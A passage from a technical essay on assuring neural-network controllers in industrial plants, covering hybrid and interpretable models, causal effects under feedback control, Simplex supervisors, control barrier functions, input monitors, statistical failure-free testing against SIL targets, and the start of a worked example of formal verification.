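The network does not have to learn how coolant temperature affects heat removal. If 5 kilowatts cross the jacket wall for each degree of temperature difference, coolant that is one degree colder removes 5 kilowatts more, whatever value the network gives for Q. Engineers can also reject any value of Q that is negative or higher than the chemistry allows.

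Physics-informed neural networks use the same equation differently. The network predicts the temperature itself, and training minimises

(error against the measurements) + λ × (violation of the heat balance)

The physics affects the training but does not appear in the finished network, which is as opaque as any other. The network may also violate the heat balance in conditions the training did not cover. A hybrid model is easier to review because engineers can still read the equation.

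A hybrid model can hide mistakes too. Suppose scale has built up on the jacket wall and nobody has updated the model. If the coolant temperature barely changed in the records, training will compensate by raising Q until the predictions match. The fit will look good, but the model will overestimate how much colder coolant would help. Engineers can avoid this by measuring the heat transfer separately, for example by filling the vessel with a hot liquid that does not react and timing how long it takes to cool.

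### What readability costs in accuracy

Newer comparisons support only part of Rudin's claim about accuracy. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuing competition between prediction methods on 51 real tabular datasets. Methods get Elo ratings, as in chess. A method 400 points ahead of another should beat it 91% of the time, and a standard random forest, which averages many decision trees, is set at 1,000 points. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) published ratings for 99 methods in *TabAbax* at the end of October 2026. The last column below shows how much lower, on average, the best method's error on each dataset was than the listed method's.

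| Method | Readable? | Elo rating | Best method's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 949 | 35% |
| Plain neural network, tuned | No | 1,202 | 21% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | Yes | 1,220 | 21% |
| CatBoost (many trees added together), tuned | No | 1,389 | 17% |
| Kumo-Tabular, default settings | No | 1,957 | 4% |

Rudin's claim holds against a plain neural network, since the 18-point gap is well within the margin of error, but not against the best opaque models of 2026. One of these, Kumo-Tabular, is a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance on a very large number of tables. Given examples from a new table, it makes predictions without further training. It leads the explainable boosting machine by 737 points, which implies a win rate of about 99%.

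Elo ratings measure how often a method wins but not by how much, and the last column suggests a smaller gap than the ratings do. Each SIL covers a tenfold range of failure rates, so cutting dangerous failures by a fifth would seldom move a safety function to another level. But average error on general data does not reliably predict dangerous failures, and the opaque model's advantage could be much larger or smaller in the rare states that a trip has to recognise.

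The performance lost by using a readable model also varies from task to task. In the tests in *XNNTab* (2025), single decision trees had F1 scores 0.01 to 0.05 below a neural network's on six of seven tables. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. On the remaining table, the tree scored 0.45 and the network 0.63. *XNNTab* also presents a neural network designed so that people can describe the features it uses. This network beat the ordinary one, or came within 0.001 of it, on all seven tables.

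Engineers can sometimes tell in advance which readable method will suit their data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tables of data. For predicting a number, explainable boosting machines did best, closely followed by symbolic regression. Both stayed near the top when the test data differed systematically from the training data, while single decision trees fell behind. Measurable features of a table, such as how nearly linear it was, helped to predict which method would do best. For sorting cases into two classes, the same features were of little use and no stable ranking emerged. A trip sorts states of the plant into "shut" and "leave open", so its designers would have to try several methods and compare them.

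All of these figures come from general collections of data, and TabArena excludes tables whose rows depend on time, such as reactor logs. The figures are reason enough to try a readable model first, but engineers cannot use them to estimate how much accuracy such a model would lose at their plant.

### Images and long rule lists

Readable models work best when each input already means something. A camera supplies millions of pixels, and a rule about the brightness of a single pixel isn't useful. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but describes neural networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of the training pictures. To identify a bird, such a network might compare the head, throat and feathers with stored examples and add up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are roughly as accurate as the networks they were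 adapted from.

If this kind of network ran a camera that protects people from a robot, a reviewer could look through the stored examples and notice that none shows a wheelchair. That would be an improvement on a list of weights. But the network is only partly readable, because the reviewer still could not see how it measures similarity, and it might match a worker's jacket with a stored example for the wrong reason.

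Long rule lists have a related problem. A reviewer can follow any single rule in a list of 2,000 but cannot see how all of them work together. Rudin cites the finding that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, give or take two. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, object that researchers often declare a whole class of models interpretable without asking whether every model in the class is equally interpretable. They find little agreement on what interpretability means or how to test it.

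One reply is to limit the model's size. Billa and colleagues found that an algorithm that searches for the best small tree produced much smaller trees than the usual method, with only slightly lower accuracy. Methods that aim for compact models took much longer to train, but this hardly matters for a trip that engineers may revise once in several years. Limiting the size does not prove that people understand the model, but engineers could test that by planting known mistakes in a rule list and counting how many the reviewers find.

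### Watching a valve and moving it

A model that described only what tends to happen together could mislead reviewers even if they understood it completely. A structural causal model distinguishes observing a variable, which changes none of the equations, from intervening on it, which replaces only that variable's equation with a chosen value.

Two equations are enough for a simplified reactor. T is now the number of degrees above the target temperature, and V is the extra opening of the coolant valve in percentage points. U is a heat disturbance, such as a warmer feed, measured by how many degrees it would add if the valve did not move. (It has nothing to do with the U in the earlier heat balance.)

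T = U − 2V

V = 0.5T

The first equation describes the vessel, where each extra point of valve opening lowers the temperature by 2 degrees. The second describes the controller, which opens the valve by half a point for each degree above target. Both equations hold when the reactor settles, and substituting the second into the first gives T = U − T, so T = U/2 and V = U/4.

| Heat disturbance U | Temperature deviation T | Extra valve opening V |
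|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 3 |

In this log, the temperature rises by 2 degrees for each point of valve opening. Any method that predicts T from V, readable or opaque, will find T = 2V and fit the log perfectly. Suppose U is 8 and an operator switches the valve to manual and sets V to 3. The controller's equation no longer applies, but the vessel's still does, so T = 8 − 6 = 2. Opening the valve by one point has lowered the temperature from 4 degrees above target to 2, whereas T = 2V predicts a rise to 6.

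The slope in the log depends entirely on the controller's setting. If the controller followed V = kT, the logged temperature would rise by 1/k degrees per point. Changing k from 0.5 to 1 would halve the slope, although the valve would cool the vessel as well as before. A model trained on the old log would then be wrong even as a description of normal operation.

Readability helps here because an engineer who saw T = 2V would notice that the sign is wrong. But constraining the model would not be enough to correct it. If the engineer required that opening the valve never raise the predicted temperature, the best fit to this log would be a flat line, and the valve would appear to have no effect.

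### Recovering the true effect

Measuring the disturbance is not enough to determine which equation describes the vessel. Under automatic control, U is always four times V, so T = U − 2V, T = U/2 and T = 2V all fit the log equally well.

Physical knowledge can help determine the valve's effect. Suppose a heat balance shows that each unit of U adds one degree when the valve stays still. The equation must then have the form T = U + bV, where b is the valve's effect. The middle row of the table gives 4 = 8 + 2b, so b is −2.

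Engineers can also find the effect by experiment, without measuring U. They leave the controller running but add a small movement D to its command, so that V = 0.5T + D. The reactor then settles at

T = U/2 − D

V = U/4 + D/2

With U steady at 8, an added movement of one point takes the temperature from 4 to 3 and the valve from 2 to 2.5. Dividing the temperature change of −1 by the valve change of 0.5 gives the true effect, −2. In a real plant U would vary, so engineers would move the valve up and down many times, on a schedule unrelated to the disturbances, and average the results.

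### The limits of causal discovery

Causal discovery programs use recorded data to estimate which variables affect which others. They rely on assumptions, and several of the usual ones do not hold in a controlled plant.

Many programs assume that causes never form a loop, but in the reactor the temperature moves the valve, which in turn changes the temperature. Splitting the record into short time steps can remove the loop, because the temperature affects the valve in the same step and the valve affects the temperature in a later one. This works only if the plant records data faster than the effects travel. If the jacket takes three minutes to respond and the database keeps ten-minute averages, the order of events is lost. *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* (2026) uses a method that accounts for delays when choosing the inputs of soft sensors, which are programs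 that estimate a quantity from other measurements.

Another common assumption, that a cause and its effect will be correlated, fails under good control. The better a controller works, the less its records show about the plant. A better controller than the one above would bring T back to zero by setting V to U/2. The log would then show the valve moving constantly while the temperature stayed the same, and a program could conclude that the valve has no effect on the temperature.

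Hidden variables cause further errors. If a new batch of catalyst speeds up the reaction and also produces more gas, the temperature and pressure will rise together. A program with no record of the catalyst may identify one as the cause of the other.

Supporters of causal models can reply that engineers seldom have to discover the structure from data. The plant's drawings show which valve supplies which jacket, and the control program contains the equation for V. Engineers usually lack only the numbers, which they can find with tests like the one above. This reply works well for a single reactor but less well for a site with thousands of instruments and decades of undocumented changes. Many simple controllers also hold a temperature steady without such equations.

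Tests also have to stop well short of the conditions that matter most to a trip. Moving the coolant valve as a test at 125 °C, with the temperature still climbing, would be too dangerous. The equations for conditions near a runaway therefore have to come from small-scale laboratory measurements and the chemistry of the reaction. Any error in them would be a systematic fault that might never show up in the plant's ordinary records.

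## The case for supervising an opaque network

Engineers may be able to keep a plant safe without a model of the whole plant. To hold a temperature below a limit, they need to know how fast it can rise at worst and how long full cooling takes to stop the rise. A few lines of conventional software can then monitor the temperature and take over the coolant valve from the neural network in time. The safety argument does not depend on the network's 4,801 weights, so nobody has to understand them.

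Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition and concentrate on containing them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, makes a more modest case for supervision as a practical complement to testing and proof while realistic systems cannot yet be completely verified.

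### The Simplex architecture

Most designs of this kind follow the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published a version that, according to Crenshaw (2008), combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

At the reactor, the network would be the high-performance controller. The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers have already shown to be safe, and a runtime supervisor decides which of the two operates the plant. The supervisor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the plant safe. The states where this is possible form the recoverable region, which Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) define by two properties in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. The region contains no unsafe state, and from any state in it, the fallback's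 next command leads to another state in it. If the fallback takes over inside the region, the plant therefore stays there. The supervisor only has to block network commands that would take the plant outside the region.

For example, a small pilot version of the reactor heats and cools much faster than the full-size vessel and must not exceed 100 °C. Its fallback opens the coolant valve fully. Engineers have concluded that the temperature never rises by more than 2 degrees a second. The supervisor reads the thermometer once a second, and cooling takes 3 seconds to stop a rise. In the worst case, one reading falls just short of the switching point, so the supervisor does nothing for another second, and the temperature then rises for 3 more seconds. The total rise is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 degrees, so the supervisor must switch to the fallback at 92 °C.

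| Time since the last reading below 92 °C | Temperature if it rises 2 degrees a second | Temperature if it rises 3 degrees a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 92 °C | 92 °C |
| 1 second: the supervisor switches | 94 °C | 95 °C |
| 4 seconds: cooling stops the rise | 100 °C | 104 °C |

If a new catalyst makes the true rise 3 degrees a second, the vessel reaches 104 °C even though the supervisor has worked as designed. If scale in the jacket lengthened the cooling delay from 3 seconds to 5, a rise of 2 degrees a second would also end at 104 °C. The guarantee depends on the model of the plant. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha make this point about Simplex in general. It handles software failures, but a physical failure can change how the plant behaves, and the original design may not work for the damaged plant. Their version, RSimplex, adds fault-tolerant control and a monitor that tracks uncertainty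 about the plant.

The problems of cause and drift remain under supervision, but it reduces them to a few numbers, which are much easier to review than the network's 4,801 weights. Engineers can measure these numbers and repeat the measurements after a change of catalyst.

Early versions of Simplex left the fallback in charge until someone switched the other controller back on. A supervisor that returns control automatically needs a stricter condition for switching back, or the two controllers may keep alternating. In the pilot reactor, the supervisor might switch to the fallback at 92 °C and return control to the network only below 85 °C.

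Proving the fallback safe in advance can be difficult too. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that proof, so the fallback can be more sophisticated.

A supervisor resembles the reactor's safety trip, except that the plant can keep running after the supervisor acts. If the trip remains in place, the supervisor may not need to be very reliable. If a network at the full-size reactor lost control once a year instead of once in ten years, the reactor would need a trip better than SIL 2. A supervisor that caught nine out of ten of these losses would bring the uncaught ones back to one in ten years, and failing one time in ten is just short of SIL 1. The supervisor must be independent of the alarm and the trip for this to work, so it would need its own thermometer.

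### Correcting the network's commands

Switching is abrupt, because the network has full control at 91 °C and none at 92 °C. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe states with a margin h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the pilot reactor, h = 100 − T. The margin may shrink, but no faster than a set multiple of its current size:

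dh/dt ≥ −γh

If γ is 0.1 per second, the temperature may rise by at most 0.1 × (100 − T) degrees a second. The limit is 1 degree a second at 90 °C but only 0.2 at 98 °C, so the temperature can approach 100 °C but not cross it. Ames and colleagues also allow other increasing functions of h in place of γh. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, the condition is no stricter than necessary, whereas some earlier methods did not let the margin shrink at all.

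A filter between the network and the valve applies the condition. At each moment, it finds the permitted command u closest to the network's command u_net by minimising (u − u_net)². Suppose the pilot reactor would heat up by 1.5 degrees a second without cooling, and each percentage point of valve opening lowers that rate by 0.02. If the network commands a 40% opening, the temperature would rise by 0.7 degrees a second.

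| Temperature | Fastest permitted rise, degrees a second | Network's command | Filter's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 1.0 | 40% | 40% |
| 95 °C | 0.5 | 40% | 50% |
| 98 °C | 0.2 | 40% | 65% |

The example leaves out the cooling delay. To allow for it, the filter would have to apply the condition to the temperature it predicts for three seconds ahead. If the reaction heated the vessel by 2.5 degrees a second, the filter would need a valve opening of 115% at 98 °C, which is impossible. Designers therefore have to choose h so that the equipment can always carry out at least one permitted command.

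Noise or a small modelling error may still push the plant past the limit. The margin h is then negative, so the condition requires it to grow, and Ames and colleagues show that this brings the system back within the limit. This helps if the limit is set safely below the point of damage, but not if the vessel bursts just above it, at 101 °C.

The filter depends on a causal model more directly than the switch does, because it calculates what moving the valve will do. If scale halved the valve's effect, the 50% opening that the filter calculates at 95 °C would let the temperature rise twice as fast as permitted. A filter built on T = 2V, the false relationship in the controller's log, would close the valve to cool the reactor.

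Filters can also disturb a controller that worked well alone. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system may oscillate for ever, drift away without limit or settle in the wrong place. For example, a robot might stop permanently in front of an obstacle, which is safe but useless. Chen and colleagues removed such resting points in simulation by tuning the controller and the filter together, but their method covers linear systems with linear controllers, not neural networks.

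### Monitors and redundant networks

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes three patterns, which designers can use alone or together: switching to a back-up without AI, constraining the AI's output, and using redundant networks. The clause favours barrier functions over fixed output limits for plants that respond slowly, and suggests using barrier functions to trigger a switch to conventional control. Fixed limits can be so tight that they largely determine the output and leave little reason to use a network, for example if a valve may move only between 60% and 65%.

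A supervisor can also switch when the network's inputs are unlike its training data, even if the plant still looks safe. Checking each measurement against its recorded range is not enough to detect this. In the reactor's records, a high temperature goes with a high coolant flow, so a high temperature with a low flow could pass both range checks even though that combination is dangerous and never occurred in training.

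One common remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how measurements vary together. For two measurements that lie x and y standard deviations from their averages and have correlation ρ, the distance d is given by

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

If temperature and flow have a correlation of 0.95 and both are two standard deviations above average, the distance is 2.0. If the flow is instead two standard deviations below average, the distance is 12.6, and the monitor can hand control to the fallback.

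Other monitors compare the network's output with a simpler model's, examine its internal activity or estimate its uncertainty. TR 5469 warns that networks that classify inputs often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. An input monitor can miss a different kind of error, since a network can also be wrong about a familiar input. It therefore works better alongside a check on the plant's state than in place of one. If the monitor itself uses AI, its developers have to consider how independent it is of the network.

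Redundancy means running several networks and taking a vote. If three networks were each wrong on 1% of inputs and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong on only 0.03%. But if all three were trained on the same reactor records, and those records include no runaway, they may well all miss the same runaway. To make shared errors less likely, TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, sensors and hardware. Developers still need evidence that the networks do not fail together, and they cannot get it from votes during normal operation.

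### Tests in simulation

Phan and colleagues built a version of Simplex that also retrains its network. In one simulation, a rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its fallback controller braked to a stop, chose a safe heading and drove on. At its top speed of 0.8 metres a second, the rover needed 0.2 metres to stop. With margins for clearance and for gaps between the sensors, the supervisor had to keep 0.41 metres free between the rover and the nearest obstacle. It returned control to the network only when at least 0.81 metres were clear.

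The supervisor stepped in on 456 of 10,000 runs. While the fallback was driving, the system calculated what the network's commands would have done and retrained the network with a heavy penalty for unsafe commands. Phan and colleagues then tested the original and retrained networks without the supervisor, on 1,000 runs each. After about 71,000 updates, the number of runs with a command that would have triggered the supervisor fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The conditions were favourable because the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, and 8 runs in 1,000 is still too many for a network without a supervisor.

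Another of their experiments shows how a supervisor can spoil training. In a simulated balancing task, they replaced each unsafe command with a safe one from the fallback and trained the network only on the replacement. The resulting networks gave unsafe commands on all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with a penalty for their own unsafe commands gave none. If training leaves out a network's unsafe commands, the supervisor may have to intervene constantly once the system is in service.

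A supervisor can also limit a network's inputs. In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) trained a network to move a simulated robot to a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. In 100,000 tests, it succeeded 90.35% of the time, failed harmlessly 4.18% of the time and hit the obstacle 5.47% of the time, even though training had penalised a collision more heavily than it rewarded reaching the goal. Every collision occurred when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away, so the researchers added a "safety function" that replaced any goal distance above 37.97 inches with 37.97 inches before it reached the network.

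In 100,000 new tests, collisions fell to 0.007%, a roughly 700-fold reduction. Success rose to 95.19%, because the network now waited for the obstacle to pass and still usually moved far enough to reach the real goal. The result is impressive for a single line of code, but it depended on the failures lying beyond one threshold. The researchers found that threshold by testing, so failures elsewhere remain possible. They also assumed that three known quantities, the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the goal, fully described every situation.

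O'Brien and colleagues also tried to predict how the original network would perform under different conditions. They divided the possible situations into 1,000 boxes, measured the failure rate in each, and weighted each rate by how often the new conditions would produce situations in that box. The predictions came within two percentage points of the observed rates. That is accurate enough for planning production but not for a SIL 2 function, whose permitted failure rate is below one percent.

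A supervisor can also calculate, as the system runs, everywhere the network could take it. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, did this for a small simulated robot whose network had learned to turn left in an empty space. They then added obstacles. Every 0.2 seconds, the program POLAR-Express calculated a region that was certain to contain every position the robot could reach under the network's control, if the model of its motion was accurate. If that region touched an obstacle, a conventional controller steered the robot around it.

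Looking further ahead gave earlier warnings but took longer to compute and made the supervisor more cautious. The fallback drove 27% of the time with 10 steps of prediction and 32% with 30 steps. Yang and colleagues assumed that the fallback was safe, so their study shows that the checking can run fast enough, but not that the whole system is safe.

The closest of these simulations to factory work is a project for the manufacturer Hitachi. *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, from the German institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a simulated robot arm that learned by trial and error to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace. The institute listed what could go wrong with the AI and surrounded it with protective measures, which it calls an AI Safety Envelope. Over 10,000 scenarios, each measure made the robot safer, and the full set worked better than any single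 measure. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the AI would have completed safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable, but it gives no rates for the safety gains or the unnecessary interventions. Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, who developed the method, write in *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (2026) that research on such architectures for AI control is still sparse.

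### Tests on hardware

More recent work has moved from simulation to real machines. Nesti and colleagues ran a network and its supervisor on a single chip, separated by a hypervisor, a small program that gives each its own memory and processor time. The network balanced a pendulum on the end of a rotating arm, and the fallback was a simple linear controller. The supervisor calculated an instability index that reached 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. At 1, the supervisor switched to the fallback, and it returned control to the network only when the index fell to 0.1. After a strong push, the network let the pendulum move towards a fall, and the fallback recovered it.

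The slowest of 10,000 trips from measurement through the network and back took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the control period of 4 milliseconds. The supervisor should also have predicted the effect of each command, because a single bad one could push the pendulum beyond recovery. Nesti and colleagues left this step out to save time, relying on their estimated region of recoverable states being smaller than the true one. They tested the estimate with variations of 5% in the model and found no unrecoverable states in the region, though they point out that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

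They also tested a rover in a corridor. Its supervisor limited the speed to 1.5 metres a second near an obstacle, then to 1 metre a second, and finally stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover still completed the course without a collision.

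The supervisor has a weakness at the sides, however. Nesti and colleagues made the side zones small to avoid needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's own top speed of 1 metre a second, a limit that the simulated attack removed. The supervisor's protection therefore depended partly on the network it was meant to guard against.

Other groups have tested similar designs. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, gave the same model of rover a separate safety system for inspecting nuclear sites and verified that the system met one selected safety requirement. *ORN-CBF* (2025) reports a ground robot whose learned barrier filter ran 200 times a second on board. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, combined a barrier filter with decision trees instead of an opaque network and tested the design with two humanoid robots and a human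 partner. Their design suggests that readable models and supervision can be used together. But none of these experiments took place in a working factory or process plant, and none showed that failures were rare enough to support a safety integrity level.

### Needless stops and missing safe states

Engineers have to design a supervisor for the worst case, even though it seldom happens. So the network can never control the pilot reactor above 92 °C, even if the product forms best at 95 °C. If the supervisor also measured how fast the temperature was rising, it could leave the network in control up to 98 °C when the rise was only half a degree a second. But engineers would then have to show that the rate could not suddenly increase.

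Monitors for unfamiliar inputs can be a greater nuisance. A monitor that checks the reactor every second makes 86,400 checks a day, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce about nine false alarms a day. Many would probably come in clusters. Operators could tolerate them if the fallback were gentle, but would soon want the monitor removed if each one shut the plant down.

Some systems have no safe stop. A pendulum falls if its controller switches off, so its fallback has to be able to balance it. Phan and colleagues also tested a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback could only turn the insulin pump off. Turning the pump off early enough prevents dangerously low blood sugar, but it cannot undo an excessive dose or lower blood sugar that is too high. The recoverable region covered only the low limit, so the guarantee did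 not apply to high blood sugar.

A chemical reactor has a less obvious version of this problem. After the feed is shut, the liquids already in the vessel may keep reacting and giving off heat, so the fallback is safe only while the cooling works. If the coolant pump has failed, switching from the network to the fallback does not help, and engineers would need another safeguard, such as emergency relief or a chemical that stops the reaction.

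### Supervising a network that interprets images

The reactor's supervisor needs only a thermometer. A network that finds people in camera images is much harder to supervise, because checking its output requires determining whether a person is there. If the supervisor relies on the network's list of obstacles and the network misses someone, the supervisor will also treat the space as empty.

Nesti and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the supervisor distances from a LiDAR (a laser scanner) instead of camera images. Their network also steered by those distances, and the camera served only to recognise a code at the end of the course. The same solution can protect people from a robot if it is acceptable for the robot to stop for every object. Distance alone is not enough if the robot must stop for a worker but push past a hanging plastic curtain.

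The supervisor could be a second network. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a learned filter for a robot that works from camera images. Without a filter, the robot's controller, deliberately trained on both safe and unsafe examples, was safe in 41% of simulated trials. The new filter kept the robot safe while changing its commands by 45% less than a comparable filter that switched to a separate safe controller. But a learned filter is opaque too. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that such a safeguard guarantees nothing until someone has formally verified it, so engineers would still have to test a neural network or prove something about it.

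## The case for testing and proving the network itself

When a network has to distinguish a worker from a pallet in a camera image, there may be no simpler sensor that can check its answer. Engineers who want to use the network anyway need enough evidence about its behaviour to rely on it directly. Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, call this approach hardening. Unlike supervision, which takes the network off the safety-critical path, hardening leaves it there and is meant to make its failures rare enough. The team, which included a researcher from the sensor maker SICK, found 54 hardening methods in 43 papers but no agreed set that a developer could follow.

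Engineers can assess a neural network's safety without interpreting its weights. They count its failures in tests, prove what they can about its outputs, and present the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Failure-free hours

Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of r per hour. It then has a chance of e^(−rt) of running for t hours without a failure. Engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below r once a clean run that long would happen by luck no more than 5% of the time:

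e^(−rt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour takes about 3 million hours of failure-free testing, or 342 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, and retraining the network to correct that failure restarts the count.

For a function that acts rarely, the same reasoning applies to demands instead of hours. The table gives the failure-free record needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a function is within the upper failure limit of each SIL.

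| Level | Demands without a failure | Continuous operation without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 29 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 299 | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 2,995 | 3,420 years |
| SIL 4 | 29,956 | 34,200 years |

Demands can be very rare, which makes the middle column harder to satisfy than it looks. The reactor trip is allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 200, and showing that it meets this limit takes 598 demands without a failure. The cooling control fails once in ten years and the operator misses one alarm in ten, so the trip gets about one demand a century. Waiting for 598 demands would take about 60,000 years, so the engineers would have to stage them. Even then, a good record would not be enough for SIL 2, because IEC 61508 also requires methods against systematic faults.

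A camera that guards a press has the opposite problem, because workers approach the press many times a day and the hourly limits therefore apply. A network that missed one person in fifty would be good enough for SIL 1 if it had to act less than once a year. With ten approaches a day, it would miss someone every five days on average, a rate more than 800 times the SIL 1 limit. To stay within that limit, it could miss no more than one approach in about 42,000.

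Manufacturers can spread the hours over many units. A thousand cameras complete 3 million hours in 125 days, and because every copy of a frozen network is identical, the record applies to all of them. But a thousand cameras pointing at similar presses under similar lamps will record much the same scenes, so they provide less evidence than a thousand cameras running for the same number of hours at varied sites.

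Counting images instead of people's approaches to the machine makes the evidence look even better than it is. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, and the press stops if the network detects a person in any of five successive images. If the network missed people in 1% of images and the misses were independent, it would miss a person in all five only once in 10 billion times. But a worker kneeling in grey overalls on a grey floor looks almost the same in all five, so a network that misses the worker in one image will probably miss them in the others. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, says that later processing can filter out scattered errors, but consecutive ones are harder to detect.

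### Simulation and earlier evidence

A simulator can supply the hours much faster. If it ran 1,000 times faster than the real reactor on each of 100 computers, it would complete 3 million hours in 30 hours. These hours are useful only if the simulator reproduces whatever makes the network fail. If a real thermometer sometimes sticks and the simulated one never does, the test will not show how the network responds to a stuck thermometer.

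Engineers can also shorten a test by concentrating on difficult conditions. Suppose the network can fail only when the reactor is within 10 degrees of its trip limit, and the reactor spends one hour in 10,000 there. A target of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour overall then allows 10⁻² failures per hour in those conditions, so 300 failure-free hours of testing there can replace 3 million ordinary ones. Both assumptions need their own evidence. If the reactor spends one hour in 1,000 near the limit, the same 300 hours support a claim of only 10⁻⁵ failures per hour overall.

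Prior evidence can shorten the test too, because a Bayesian calculation combines it with the new results. In a simple version, 2 million relevant failure-free hours reduce a 3-million-hour test to 1 million hours. If the earlier hours came from a different reactor and the engineers give them half weight, the test takes 2 million hours. No formula determines the right weight, so a company in a hurry would be tempted to choose a generous one.

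All of these methods assume that future conditions will resemble the tested ones. Burton defines the true failure rate by weighting each input by how often it occurs in operation, and notes that nobody can know those frequencies perfectly for a complex system. Suppose the reactor's network always fails when high pressure coincides with a slow stirrer, which happens once in 5 million hours. The network has a 55% chance of passing a 3-million-hour test. If the plant then switches to a thicker reactant and the combination occurs every 5,000 hours, the failure rate rises a thousandfold without any change to the network's weights.

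### Test coverage

Software testers measure coverage as well as hours of testing. One of the more demanding coverage measures, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) explains why MC/DC does not suit neural networks. If every unit applies a smooth curve such as the arctangent, the program contains no decisions, so a single test satisfies MC/DC. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) does contain a decision, because it replaces negative values with zero and is therefore either off or on. The number of on/off combinations grows exponentially with the number of units, so the team considers MC/DC intractable for ReLU networks. The reactor controller's 128 units have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, though many may be impossible.

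A weaker measure would require only that each unit has been both on and off in some test. That is achievable, but a tiny network shows how little it can reveal. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, and its output must never exceed 0.6:

y = relu(x) − 0.5 · relu(x − 0.5)

Above zero, the first unit is always on, and the second switches on when x passes 0.5. Tests at x = 0.25 and x = 0.6 cover both combinations. The outputs are 0.25 and 0.55, so both tests pass, but at x = 1 the output is 0.75. The tests covered every branch, but only one of the infinitely many inputs in each.

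Measuring which situations the tests cover is more useful. Burton recommends dividing the operating conditions into classes, testing each class and searching for unusual cases. For a camera, there might be four options each for clothing, posture, lighting, distance and background, which makes 1,024 combinations. Sixteen well-chosen tests can cover every pair of options, such as kneeling in dim light. But even testing all 1,024 combinations would leave out any posture that nobody listed.

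Burton also doubts that coverage inside a network necessarily reflects anything that leads to unsafe errors. Zhang and Li (2019) reviewed 83 papers in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, and test completeness was one of the five main themes. None of the papers focused on common cause failures, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

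### Bounds and case splitting

Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. It can therefore rule out the failure at x = 1 without trying inputs one by one. Zhang and Li note that IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods for software at high SILs, so assessors should be familiar with this kind of evidence.

Suppose the developer corrects the tiny network's faulty weight:

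y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5)

The simplest verification method calculates a range for each unit and passes the ranges forward. As x goes from 0 to 1, relu(x) also goes from 0 to 1, and relu(x − 0.5) goes from 0 to 0.5. The output is the difference between the two, so it must lie between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1, but this does not prove that it stays below 0.6. The range is too wide because the method treats the two units as independent. An output of 1 would require x to be 1 for the first unit and no more than 0.5 for the second.

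Splitting the problem at 0.5 removes the impossible combination.

| Input | relu(x) | relu(x − 0.5) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | x | 0 | x, which goes from 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | x | x − 0.5 | Always 0.5 |

The exact range is 0 to 0.5, which proves that y never exceeds 0.6.

Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. For any number α from 0 to 1, relu(z) is never less than αz. The second unit's output is therefore at least α(x − 0.5), and so

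y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

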